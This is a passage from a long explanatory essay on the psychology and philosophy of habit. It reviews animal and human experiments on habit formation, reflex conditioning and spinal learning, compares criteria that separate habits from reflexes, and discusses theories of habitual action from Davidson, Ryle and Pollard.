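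Both ideas go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under his law of effect, animals repeat actions that lead to rewards. He also proposed a less famous law of exercise, under which people tend to repeat their earlier actions whether or not these were rewarded (*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, 2025).

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the effect of repetition by varying how often participants made a response separately from how much it was worth. The more often participants had chosen an action during training, the stronger their habit was afterwards. This kind of habit was only weakly related to the kind that value-based tests measure, so "habit" may refer to more than one thing.

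Repetition therefore seems to contribute to habits, but the rat experiments suggest that it is not the only cause. Adams's rats pressed about 500 times in two days without forming a habit. In another of Bouton's experiments, the rats that earned food during only half of the tones had as many rewarded trials as the other group, plus unrewarded ones. They had more chances to repeat the response but remained goal-directed. Miller and colleagues' theory could accommodate these results if something other than repetition determines when a habit takes control.

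### Turning a habit back into a goal-directed action

Bouton's experiments suggest that practice does not erase goal-directed control, so an animal with a habit need not relearn the results of its behaviour. His rats pressed a lever long enough to form a habit, and some then had a single session in which the lever delivered sugar pellets instead of the usual grain pellets, or the reverse. Devaluing the original food then reduced their pressing. It also reduced pressing in rats that had an unexpected meal of a different food shortly before the test.

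Moving the rats to a different box also restored goal-directed control. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats briefly in one box, where their lever pressing was goal-directed, and then for much longer in a second, where it became a habit. After the experimenters devalued the food in both boxes, the rats pressed less in the first box but kept pressing in the second. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control in a particular setting and leaves the earlier knowledge intact.

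Kyle Smith, Ann Graybiel and colleagues (2012) interrupted a habit in rats by acting directly on the brain. They trained the rats to run through a T-shaped maze to one of two rewards, and used a devaluation test to confirm that the runs had become habitual. They had made nerve cells in the infralimbic cortex, a small region near the front of the brain, sensitive to light, so that light would disrupt the cells' activity. They shone the light only during the runs, which took about three seconds each.

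Control rats kept running to the devalued reward. According to *Investigating habits* (2014), rats with the region switched off made about half as many of these runs when a signal directed them there. The effect appeared within three runs on average, and sometimes during the first. Over the following weeks, the rats developed a new pattern of running. When the experimenters switched the region off again, the new pattern stopped and the old one returned within about two runs. Switching the region off did not measurably affect the rats' general ability to perform or their desire for the reward.

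In *Using Optogenetics to Study Habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2013) argue that the speed of these changes suggests the brain monitors habitual behaviour from moment to moment. Graybiel adds in MIT's *How the brain controls our habits* that part of the cortex stays devoted to controlling a habit, even though habits free up the rest. It is less certain that this region, the infralimbic cortex, specialises in habits. Bouton describes an experiment in which inactivating it reduced a heavily practised response that devaluation tests had shown to be goal-directed. The region may therefore support any well-practised behaviour, goal-directed or not. Still, the return of the old pattern shows that a new habit can block an earlier one without erasing it.

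### Stale popcorn

Human habits can also persist when people dislike the result. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or seven days old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was stale or fresh, even though they disliked it stale. People without a strong habit ate less when it was stale. The habitual eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh when they watched music videos in a meeting room.

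In a second experiment, some of the cinema-goers had to eat with the hand they did not normally use. Habitual eaters then ate less stale popcorn than fresh. The change probably interrupted a practised sequence of movements and made people pay attention to what they were eating, because awkwardness alone would not explain why the taste began to matter. The two experiments fit the view of Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) that settings, times of day and previous actions trigger habits directly, without first activating a goal.

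Adams's rats pressed the lever without receiving the bad food, while the cinema-goers in the popcorn study tasted stale popcorn with every handful. A stored value that moved a tenth of the way towards each new result would have dropped quickly. That they kept eating therefore fits Miller and colleagues' theory better, unless stored values change very slowly after years of good popcorn.

Neal and colleagues studied popcorn habits that people had already formed. People who often eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice, such as how much they care about freshness. To find out whether practice makes human behaviour rigid, experimenters have to give some people more practice than others.

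### Three days of practice

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) ran a human version of the rat experiment. Participants learned to press keys in response to abstract images and earned two kinds of snack. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The 16 people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing. For years this was the only experiment to show that extra practice makes people less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value.

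*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments in which longer practice did not make behaviour more rigid. In one, 74 students learned to press a pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so the students no longer had any reason to respond to its signal. Those who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal when it appeared. Longer practice also made no difference when the threat was a loud noise, when the task involved a different kind of reward learning, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

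Pool and colleagues (2022) also tried Tricomi's method, at several sites. Gera and colleagues (2023) tried it with participants in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of scanning encouraged habits. Neither group found an effect of longer training. But most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training, so both groups suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that further practice has no additional effect.

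In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these participants were still pursuing the snack. People who are full know they will be hungry again, and the participants did not have to eat the snacks straight away. Some may also have stopped eating before they were really full, or pressed because they were bored. Their behaviour would then look habitual to an experimenter who assumed they no longer wanted the reward.

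To remove this ambiguity, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both of which earned money. After training, a message announced that one of the two would now cost money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour in response. The share was 56% among those who had trained for one day and 77% among those who had trained for three, although it should have fallen if practice had made them rigid. Most of the remaining students also adjusted to some degree. Some students never pressed for the costly item during the test, but the analysis still classified them as insensitive because they had pressed so little beforehand that their behaviour could hardly change.

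The students who changed least tended to find the costly item more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the earlier data. Participants whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their pressing less, but the correlations were modest (0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's), so failed devaluation probably does not account for all the persistent pressing. The experiment also had no comparison group that used food, and being told that something has lost its value may encourage deliberation more than feeling full does. Still, the results make it unlikely that one day of Tricomi's task gives most people a habit.

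A contingency test avoids the question of whether people still want the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could press a key once per second for coins. During training, they practised with one signal four times as much as with another. Pressing in a given second had a 60% chance of paying out, and not pressing never paid out. In the test, pressing still paid out 60% of the time, but not pressing paid out 90% of the time, so it was best to stop pressing.

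In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the share of seconds in which they pressed fell from 90% to 38% for the heavily practised signal and from 88% to 36% for the other. Practice also had no reliable effect in experiments with 57 and 147 participants. Those who kept pressing tended to believe that it still helped, so they persisted more from a mistake about the task than from habit. Dickinson's rats had lost their sensitivity to a similar change after 360 rewards.

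### Half a second to respond

Participants in the failed experiments could take their time, which could have hidden a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) that removed this freedom. Participants learned which of four responses went with each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli and controlled how long participants had to prepare.

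When participants had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those with four days of practice were more likely to make the old response by mistake. With more time, the difference disappeared, so the same people could show a habit or not depending on how long they had. Luque and colleagues found something similar after three days of training. Participants chose correctly after devaluation, but when they had no more than half a second, they switched to the new response more slowly after longer practice. With four seconds, the delay disappeared.

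Practice apparently makes the old response available quickly, and goal-directed control replaces that response if there is time. If so, the earlier experiments may have created habits without detecting them. Bouton suggests another possibility, that a surprising feature of the procedure turned the habits back into goal-directed actions. The type of test may also matter. Du and Haith (2025) found that the choice of which response to make becomes habitual more readily than the decision to respond at all. Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another, whereas Tricomi's and Molinero's only had to stop pressing.

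Lack of attention can have much the same effect as lack of time. Nelson quotes a man who took part in a diary study by the psychologist James Reason. On his way to get his car out, the man passed through the back porch and put on his boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. Nobody was hurrying him. The porch set off a familiar routine while he was not paying attention, and he could presumably have stopped as soon as he noticed.

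A few days of laboratory practice may tell us little about habits that people have had for decades. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) suggests that a measurable increase in habit strength may take weeks or months of repetition. In its experiments, practice did not make people less sensitive to changes in value, but it did make their responses feel more automatic, and people who reported this feeling made more habitual slips. However, Molinero and colleagues cite Hardwick's work as evidence that extending practice from days to weeks adds little. Even the cinema-goers, with years of practice, responded to the taste of the popcorn when they had to eat with their other hand.

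The evidence supports a limited kind of rigidity in healthy people. A habit can determine what someone does when they are rushed, distracted, or in a familiar setting that gives them no reason to think. But it seldom stops them from doing something else once they notice it no longer serves them and have a moment to respond. For example, a practised response that is hard to suppress after 400 milliseconds may be easy to replace a second later.

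## What separates a learned habit from an innate reflex?

A practised response can be as fast and inflexible as a knee-jerk when someone is in a hurry, but most people would still distinguish a habit from an innate reflex. The obvious difference is that habits come from experience. Habits also seem easier to change, easier to stop, more sensitive to their results and more closely connected with a person's other aims. Finally, habits depend on the brain, while the knee-jerk needs only the spinal cord. All six differences hold for textbook examples, but each is less clear in some other cases.

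### Reflexes that come from experience

A dog has to learn to salivate at the sound of a metronome, but Pavlov still classed the response as a reflex. According to Chirimuuta, Pavlov attributed all behaviour to conditioned and unconditioned reflexes. In 1929 two adherents of this theory, Hull and Baernstein, wrote that more and more researchers regarded the conditioned reflex as the basic mechanism of ordinary habits, which would make a habit a reflex with a learned trigger.

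A conditioned blink is learned, but it is quick and involves no choice. Experimenters sound a tone and then puff air at one eye, and after enough repetitions the eye closes at the tone. The link between tone and blink may not be wholly new. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that current theories assume an existing connection in the cerebellum, which training strengthens.

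A conditioned blink and a lever-pressing habit are both learned from experience, but in different ways. In blink conditioning, a puff of air follows a tone whatever the animal does, whereas a rat gets food because it presses the lever. A habit therefore requires the animal to repeat a response, while a conditioned reflex requires only that one stimulus regularly precede another.

Experience also shapes some reflexes that look innate. When something painful touches a rat's hind paw, the withdrawal reflex contracts the muscles that move the touched skin away. Each muscle responds most strongly to pain in the area of skin that it withdraws most effectively. In his thesis, *Spontaneous Movements during Sleep Guide Spinal Self-organization* (2003), Petersson argues that genes could hardly specify the connections between skin and muscle in detail, because the right pattern depends on the build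 of each body.

The connections are crude at first. Young rats twitch in their sleep, and the resulting touch signals from the skin carry information to the spinal cord about which patch of skin each muscle moves. Over about a week in the first three weeks of life, the wrong connections weaken or disappear and the useful ones settle at a suitable strength. Pain would be a poor guide for this process, because rats encounter very little of it at that age. Rats are born at an early stage of development, so the equivalent period in humans falls before birth.

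Petersson, Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues (2003), in *Spontaneous muscle twitches during sleep guide spinal self-organization*, simulated this process on a computer and found that it could account for how well the reflex fits the body. They also showed that touch signals from twitches changed the reflexes of young rats as they had predicted. According to *Sensory feedback synchronizes motor and sensory neuronal networks in the neonatal rat*, artificial touch signals during the twitches made the withdrawal reflex go wrong more often. These signals should have made no difference if the reflex simply matured according to a genetic plan.

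A rat's own movements therefore help shape its withdrawal reflex. But the reflex is not a habit, because the rat did not acquire it by repeatedly withdrawing its paw from painful things, and it was in place before the rat had much need for it.

### Lehrman's attack on instinct

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman challenged the practice of dividing behaviour into innate and acquired. He was criticising Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. One of Lorenz's examples of instinct was the way a greylag goose retrieves a stray egg, by hooking her bill over it and pulling it back to the nest. Every greylag does this in much the same way.

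Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, explains that Lehrman accepted such observations but not the label "innate". He argued that behaviour develops in stages, as the existing organism interacts with its surroundings at each stage, and does not exist in miniature in a fertilised egg. Lehrman cited a theory that chicks peck as they do because their heartbeat made their heads bob inside the egg. Anyone who called pecking innate would have had no reason to look for such a cause.

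Lehrman also objected to the inferences people draw from the word. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* gives the example of a scientist who finds that a behaviour develops reliably in many environments and concludes that it must also fit Lorenz's model of how instinct works. A behaviour can have the first property without the second. The withdrawal reflex supports Lehrman on this point, since it shows that a response can be useful and look built in yet depend on experience.

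In a 1965 reply, Lorenz conceded that no behaviour as a whole is innate. He instead applied the distinction between innate and learned to the information that makes behaviour fit its environment, which he argued can come only from natural selection or individual learning. An experimenter can test which by raising an animal without the relevant experience. If a bird that has never heard its species' song sings it anyway, the form of the song can't have come from listening.

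Browne supports Lorenz with a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Female sticklebacks normally court males with red bellies. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, the males turned black about 8,000 years ago. When these females could choose between a black male and a red one, they chose red five times out of six. They could not have learned this preference from the males around them, so it probably dates from when the males were red.

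Lorenz's revised distinction is better than his original one, but it applies to aspects of a response rather than to whole responses. In the withdrawal reflex, natural selection explains why the rat's paw moves away from pain at all, while the rat's own twitches supply the details of which muscle moves which skin. In lever pressing, the rat learns what the lever does, but its hunger is not learned.

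Dhein defends the concept of instinct in another way, arguing that Lehrman's main argument applies only to research on how behaviour develops, not on how it works in the adult animal. In studies of adult behaviour, "instinct" refers to a loose group of properties. An instinctive response starts automatically when a trigger occurs, may run to completion without further input, and doesn't require the animal to know its purpose. Finding one of these properties doesn't prove the others are present, but it gives scientists a reason to test for them.

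His example is the desert ant *Cataglyphis*, which finds its way home partly by tracking how far it has walked. It measures this by both its strides and how fast the ground moves past its eyes. When Wolf and colleagues (2018) made the two measures disagree, the ants often walked a compromise distance. To explain this, the researchers proposed a model in which each measure fills its own tank on the way out and empties it on the way back. They adapted it from Lorenz's model of instinct, but here the tanks hold memories of the ant's latest journey.

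This defence gives scientists a reason to keep the concept of instinct, but it no longer separates the innate from the learned, because a practised habit can also start automatically and run without any thought of its purpose. A habit must come from experience, but experience also produces or shapes many responses that are not habits.

### Training a reflex with rewards

Reflexes can change with training, which counts against the second suggestion, that habits can change and reflexes can't. Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues have been testing this since 1978 on the stretch reflex, the type that includes the knee-jerk. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* (Thompson and Wolpaw, 2014) describes the first experiment. Each monkey held its elbow at a fixed angle against a steady force, and then a brief extra push stretched its biceps. Some monkeys received a reward if the muscle's earliest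 response was larger than a set value, and others if it was smaller. The reflex changed in the rewarded direction in 10 of 11 monkeys.

Later experiments used the H-reflex, in which an electrical pulse to the nerve replaces the stretch, so a change in the muscle's stretch sensors alone could not explain the results. Rats with implanted electrodes moved freely around their cages. For ten days the experimenters only measured the reflex, and for the next fifty the rats earned food pellets for making it larger or smaller. The pulse came only when the muscle's resting activity was within a fixed range, so a rat could not succeed just by tensing or relaxing its leg.

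| | Rats and monkeys | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 50 days | 24 sessions over 8 weeks |
| Amount of training | 2,000 to 6,000 trials a day in rats | 225 trials a session |
| Reward | Food or juice | A green bar on a screen |
| Reflex after training it up | About 175% of its original size | About 140% |
| Reflex after training it down | About 55% | About 69% |

Training worked in 75 to 80% of subjects, and in the others the reflex stayed close to its original size. The people completed only about 5,400 trials each, a few per cent of the rats' total. Together with the earlier quadriceps experiment, these results show that reward can change even a reflex that crosses a single synapse.

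Not every reflex adjusts easily. As its title indicates, *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change and short-term motor practice* found no such adaptation in the human reflex that pulls a limb away from pain. The stretch reflex did change, but it took weeks, whereas a driver can usually get used to an automatic car much faster. But speed is a matter of degree, and some habits last for decades, so openness to change can't separate habits from reflexes.

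### A leg that learns without the brain

The animals in Wolpaw's experiments had intact brains. *Metaplasticity and behavior* argues that the brain learned the connection between reflex and reward, and that the spinal cord stored the result. To test whether the cord could learn by itself, James Grau and his colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats in the upper back, so that no signals could pass along the cord between the brain and the hind legs.

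*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw. When that leg hangs low, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit, and a shock to a leg muscle makes the leg bend upwards. A second rat, the yoked partner, receives the same shocks at the same times, regardless of its own leg's position.

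The first rat's leg stays up for longer and longer, so it receives fewer shocks. The yoked rat's leg jerks at each shock but doesn't stay up any longer. After 30 minutes, Grau and colleagues let both groups control the shocks and compared them with rats that had received no shocks before. The rats that had already controlled the shocks relearned the response faster than the previously unshocked rats learned it. The yoked rats failed to learn it.

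The yoked rats' failure surprised the researchers, who had expected them to do as well as the newcomers. As little as six minutes of uncontrollable shock could prevent learning a day later, even if the earlier shocks had gone to the other leg or the tail. A period of controllable shock beforehand protected rats from this effect. Experience had therefore changed both the position of the leg and the spinal cord's ability to learn.

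A more recent experiment identified some of the nerve cells involved. According to RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, mice learned to keep their legs up within ten minutes, without input from the brain, and the effect was still there the next day. The researchers used six types of mouse, each with a different group of spinal cells disabled. VIB's *Wired to learn and remember* (2024) reports that cells towards the back of the cord were necessary for learning and cells towards the front for remembering. When the researchers silenced the front cells on the second day, the legs behaved as if they had never been trained, while silencing the back cells had no effect.

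### Is this learning without an agent?

Some psychologists deny that the spinal cord learns, arguing that true learning forms a new association, whereas training the cord only modifies a response it already had. A shock makes the leg bend even before training, and training makes it stay bent longer. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* similarly distinguishes reshaping an innate response from acquiring an arbitrary one, such as a response that a quite different reward could also have taught. By this distinction, spinal cords only reshape innate responses, though what they acquire with one leg helps them learn with the other.

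Grau and colleagues reply that animals rarely learn anything from nothing. Even pressing a lever for food builds on what rats already tend to do. This weakens the claim that spinal learning is not learning. Still, reward can attach many responses to many situations in an intact rat, while the isolated cord learned a variation on a movement that the shock already produced.

If the cord does learn, that is a problem for the idea that learning is enough for agency. Räz requires that contact with the environment change the function that produces a system's output, and the trained cord seems to meet this condition. But it would be odd to say that the rat is holding up its leg. Because the cord is severed, the rat's brain can't feel or move the leg, so the rat can't lower it to scratch or walk. Burge's view explains the oddity. It attributes action to the whole organism, so a useful response learned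 by only part of the rat is not something the rat does.

A supporter of Räz could consistently answer that the cord and leg together form a very simple agent of their own, but that would not make the movement the rat's action. Learning within an animal therefore isn't enough to make the resulting behaviour something the animal does.

### Holding a response back

Drivers used to a manual car can stop themselves from reaching for the clutch in an automatic, but they can't stop a knee-jerk reflex. The ability to stop a response seems to distinguish habits from reflexes better than the ability to change it, because it concerns what someone can do at the time rather than after weeks of training.

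Thompson and Wolpaw describe experiments that show how this power depends on speed. People or monkeys held a joint steady, and a sudden force stretched one of the muscles. They were instructed beforehand either to oppose the stretch or not to. The muscle responded in several bursts. The instruction not to oppose the stretch had little or no effect on the first burst, which involves only the spinal cord, but it greatly reduced the middle bursts and abolished the last one, which was clearly intentional.

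The ability to hold back a response therefore increases with the time available, and there is no sharp boundary between reflexes and deliberate movements. People can partly control some reflexes that are slower than the knee-jerk. For example, they can often keep hold of a hot dish until they reach the table, or delay a cough until the music gets louder.

Hardwick's experiment on rushed responses showed that whether people act on a habit also depends on how much time they have. A person who is rushed may be as unable to stop a habit as a reflex. With a little more time, the person could usually replace the habit, but most people cannot stop the knee-jerk reflex by an effort of will, even with ample warning.

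Someone can change a reflex through training without being able to stop it on a given occasion. The nervous systems of the people who reduced their H-reflex over eight weeks gradually came to produce a smaller response. These people did not hold the reflex back on each trial, as one holds back a remark.

### Responses that one decision sets up

The stretch experiments also illustrate what psychologists call a prepared reflex, an automatic response that depends on an earlier decision. Before the force arrives, the person decides whether to resist it. The middle bursts come too soon after the force to be clearly intentional, but their size depends on that decision. Similarly, the sound of a starting gun sets off a sprinter without fresh deliberation, but only because the sprinter is ready to run.

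The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer (1999) studied everyday plans of this kind, which he called implementation intentions. They have the form "if I meet this situation, I will do that", such as "if I pass the pharmacy on the way home, I will collect my prescription". Gollwitzer argued that once someone has made such a plan, the situation controls the action, so seeing the pharmacy can prompt the person to go in without further thought.

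An if-then plan resembles a habit in that a cue triggers the response, but the cue gets its influence from one decision, not many repetitions. The plan is also easier to drop when it no longer serves the person's aims. Someone who plans to collect medicine when passing the pharmacy can walk on if the pharmacist has rung to say it isn't ready, whereas someone who goes into the same shop every evening out of habit might still turn towards the door.

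These plans show that a response can be automatic without being innate or habitual. They also show why not deciding at the moment of response is weak evidence that a person lacks control. The person may have made the decision earlier and may still be able to cancel it.

### Sensitivity to results

A reflex can depend on its results more than a habit does, and by that standard it looks more intelligent. The trained stretch reflex grew when a larger response brought juice and shrank when a smaller one did. But in a devaluation test, a rat with an overtrained lever press keeps pressing even when it no longer wants the food.

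The confusion arises because "sensitive to results" can mean either that past results shaped a response or that the response depends on how much the result is worth now. Past results shaped both the monkey's reflex and the rat's lever press, but neither appears to depend much on the result's present value. Thompson and Wolpaw report that a trained change in the H-reflex lasted at least several days after researchers cut off all input from the brain. During that time, no information about whether the animal still wanted its reward could have reached the reflex.

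Trained changes in human reflexes can also last after the feedback stops. *Enhancing neurorehabilitation by targeting beneficial plasticity* reports on 13 people with partial spinal injuries who learned to reduce an H-reflex while walking. The change lasted at least six months after training ended.

Conditioned reflexes can be insensitive to results in both senses. Grau and colleagues describe pigeons that saw a coloured light whenever grain was about to appear, and came to approach the light. This response developed because the light predicted food, even though approaching it had never brought them any. When the light was some distance from the grain, the pigeons still went to the light and so got less to eat.

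The spinal rats are harder to classify. Their legs stayed up only if the shocks depended on leg position, which looks like learning from results. But Grau and colleagues found that the start of the shock drove the learning, not the relief when it ended. They suggest that the cord responds to a regular pairing between a leg position and a shock. It would not need to represent the shock as something to avoid.

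Sensitivity to past results distinguishes the lever press from the conditioned blink, but not from the trained stretch reflex. Only goal-directed actions are sensitive to the current value of their results, so using that as the test would exclude habits.

### Connection with other aims

A driver who brakes out of habit whenever the car in front slows down may instead steer into an empty lane if a lorry is closing fast from behind. The braking is automatic, but it is part of driving somewhere safely, and the driver can give it up when it conflicts with that. The knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, occurs regardless of what the patient wants to do.

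But reflexes do contribute to what people and animals are trying to do. Thompson and Wolpaw describe rats that limped after an injury to one side of the spinal cord. Rewarding them for a larger H-reflex in the weak leg made their steps even again, while rats whose reflex the researchers only measured kept limping. In 13 people with partial spinal injuries, reducing an overactive reflex made walking faster and more symmetrical. In healthy rats, the trained reflex changed muscle activity during walking, but other muscles apparently compensated, so the rats still walked evenly.

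A reflex can support walking without depending on the wish to walk. The stretch reflex, for example, occurs when a muscle lengthens suddenly, even if the person is sitting on an examination table. The distinction between a habit and a reflex depends on whether the individual can use, withhold or replace the response to pursue another aim.

Some innate behaviour is more closely connected with aims than the knee-jerk is. Dhein recounts a theory by the American animal psychologist Wallace Craig (1918), in which instinctive behaviour has two phases. An animal that lacks something first searches restlessly, and learning can make the search more effective. When it finds the right stimulus, it performs a fixed, reflex-like reaction and comes to rest. This reaction may be unlearned, but the whole search leads up to it. Connection with other aims therefore distinguishes habits from simple reflexes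 better than from instincts.

The overtrained lever press is an intermediate case. Bouton's rats' lever pressing became goal-directed again after a change of box, so the connection between the response and their aims had become inactive but still existed.

### Spinal cord or brain?

The last suggestion is that reflexes belong to the spinal cord and habits to the brain. Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that the philosopher John Dewey rejected such a sharp division in 1886, calling the difference between reflexes in the spinal cord and speech in the brain one "of degree, not of kind". Later experiments support him, at least on reflexes and learning.

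Pavlov located conditioned reflexes in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, because they disappeared when he removed it. Grau and colleagues describe a simpler kind of conditioning that survives without any brain. Richard Thompson and his students worked with animals whose spinal cords they had cut. They stimulated one leg nerve weakly and then another strongly enough to make the leg bend. After repeated pairing, the weak stimulus made the leg bend more than it did in animals that had received the two stimuli separately. Reversing the order of the stimuli produced no learning, and repeating the weak stimulus alone made the learned response fade, as in ordinary conditioning.

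The reward-trained stretch reflex involves both the spinal cord and the brain. As *Heksor* explains, the pathway from nerve to muscle is entirely spinal, but signals from the brain influence it. The brain is also needed to maintain the trained change. Thompson and Wolpaw report that without the part of the cortex that controls movement, a reflex reduced by training stays reduced for only 5 to 10 days. The cerebellum is needed to keep it reduced beyond about 40 days.

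Some of the spinal rats' memory was outside the central nervous system. After 30 minutes of training, the leg stayed up even when Grau's group numbed the spinal cord, cut the nerve to the leg or removed the trained section of the cord. It dropped when they used the drug curare to block the chemical signal between nerve and muscle. Training had apparently made the muscle more responsive to that signal.

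The location of a response's pathway is still useful evidence. A very short pathway leaves little time for other information to affect the response, and a severed one prevents the animal's wishes from affecting it. Interrupting a small region of the cortex, as Smith and Graybiel did, can also show that an animal can still behave another way. But these facts matter because of what the pathway allows the animal to do, since two responses could run through different places and be equally easy to stop.

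### Five cases compared

The table applies all six criteria to five cases. The "trained stretch reflex" is the reflex that Wolpaw's group changed by rewarding animals with intact brains.

| | Knee-jerk | Conditioned blink | Trained stretch reflex | Overtrained lever press | Driver's braking habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comes from experience** | No | Yes | Its size does | Yes | Yes |
| **Can change later** | Slowly, with special training | Yes | Yes, over weeks | Yes | Yes |
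| **Can stop at the time** | No | Partly | Hardly at all | Yes, if something restores goal-directed control | Yes, given a moment |
| **Sensitive to results** | No | No | To past rewards | To past rewards, hardly to present value | Yes, if the driver notices them |
| **Connected with other aims** | No | Hardly | Only through the training | Weakly | Yes |
| **Main location** | Spinal cord | Brain | Spinal cord, with support from the brain | Brain | Brain |

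No single row separates the two habits from all three reflexes without qualification. The best combination of criteria counts a response as a habit if the individual acquired it by repeating it, could stop or replace it after noticing it, and could do so to serve some other aim. The last two criteria concern abilities, so a habit can meet them even when the person is too rushed or distracted to intervene.

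Each part of the combination excludes something the others would allow. Breathing can be controlled, as when a diver holds their breath to reach the bottom, but nobody learned to breathe by practising. An if-then plan is also easy to cancel for the sake of other aims, but forming it takes only one decision. The trained stretch reflex depends on thousands of repetitions, but the animal can't stop it when the pulse arrives.

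The conditioned blink is an unclear case because people can suppress it to some extent, and because the eye closes on every training trial even though people learn the response from the pairing of tone and puff. The overtrained lever press is also unclear, because a rat that stops pressing in a new box has kept the ability to respond to its other aims, but may not use it at any point during a test in the old box. Whether the press counts as a habit or something closer to a reflex then depends on how much help from its surroundings the rat is allowed in using that ability.

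## Is acting from habit something the agent does?

A driver who reaches out of habit for a clutch that isn't there moves their own foot and could have kept it still. Most people would say the driver did something. Philosophers have found this hard to justify, because the best-known theory of action explains what people do by their beliefs and desires, and a habit seems able to produce behaviour without either.

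### A belief, a desire and a light switch

The theory comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's reason is his desire for light and his belief that flipping the switch will produce it. People often have reasons that play no part in what they do, so Davidson adds that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action.

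The person in Nelson's example flips the light switch in a dark room out of habit, even after it has broken. Even while the switch still works, the desire for light and the belief that the switch will provide it may play no part in the movement. If Wood and colleagues are right that settings trigger habits without first activating a goal, the dark room is enough to start the movement. The philosopher Felletti adds that people often act from habit while thinking about something more complex, such as planning the week.

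Davidson's theory may be able to account for some habitual actions. It does not require people to think about their reasons beforehand, and his notion of desire includes permanent traits of character. A lasting preference for lit rooms could therefore cause a movement that the person never considers. But the preference would still have to cause the movement, and the psychological evidence casts doubt on whether it does. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held a similar theory, conceded in 1970 that he had not designed his own with habits in mind.

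### Drill and training

Gilbert Ryle ranked habit below skill in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He contrasted an adult walking along a pavement by "blind habit" with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests each foothold and is ready for emergencies. In his view, each habitual performance is a copy of the ones before, while people acting with skill are still learning, because each performance can improve on the last. Ryle thought drill produces habits and training produces skills. A recruit can learn to slope arms by repeating the same motions, but not to read a map.

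Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, recount that Soviet soldiers landed in Cuba on a secret mission and, because of their drill, marched away in perfect formation, exactly what they should have avoided. Their marching was not intelligent, but it was still something they did. An officer could have stopped it with one word, and would have had good reason to be angry with them. Ryle's contrast concerns how intelligently people act, so it does not show that people who act from habit are not acting.

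The contrast is also too sharp. Kalis and Ometto cite research that recognises other kinds of habit, such as those of basketball players, who constantly adjust practised movements to the game. Bernacer, Lombo and Murillo (2015) make a similar point about pianists in *Habits*. Practice frees pianists to improvise and to attend to the interpretation of the music, whereas a habit that was only a fixed routine would limit them to the sequences they had rehearsed.

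### The power to step in

In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) argues that many habitual acts are full actions even when the agent has no reason in mind. He defines a habitual action as one that the agent does repeatedly, does automatically (without deliberating or trying), and is responsible for. The responsibility need not be moral, since it also covers cases such as a partner being impatient with someone who bites their nails.

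Pollard uses an idea from the philosopher Peter Strawson to work out which behaviour people are responsible for. We feel gratitude, resentment and similar attitudes towards people for what they do, but not for what merely happens to them. Someone may resent a rival bidder for raising an arm at an auction, but not if a neighbour nudged the arm up. A British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais deserves blame, and habit is no excuse. A nervous tic may annoy other people, but it would be unfair to resent the person who has it.

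Pollard explains these reactions by whether the person can do anything about the behaviour. He calls the ability to prevent behaviour, or to stop it once it has started, "intervention control". People can resent a smoker for lighting up, but their resentment tends to fade if they learn that the smoker has tried patches, gum and hypnosis without success. Pollard would class such smoking as a compulsion. Intervention control also separates habits from the knee-jerk reflex, which a patient can't prevent.

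An agent can have this power without using it. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls if they are happy with the car's speed and direction, but the car is still under their guidance because they are ready to brake or steer. Pollard's account allows habits to work in much the same way, so there need not be a belief and a desire behind each practised movement.

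### The old house

A slip is a harder case, because the person would have intervened had they noticed the mistake. Suppose a woman moves house and, a week later, drives home from work thinking about a meeting. At the junction where she should now turn right, she turns left, as she has for ten years, and ends up outside her old house. She is awake and steering throughout, and she brakes for pedestrians. If a passenger had asked where she was going, she would have turned round.

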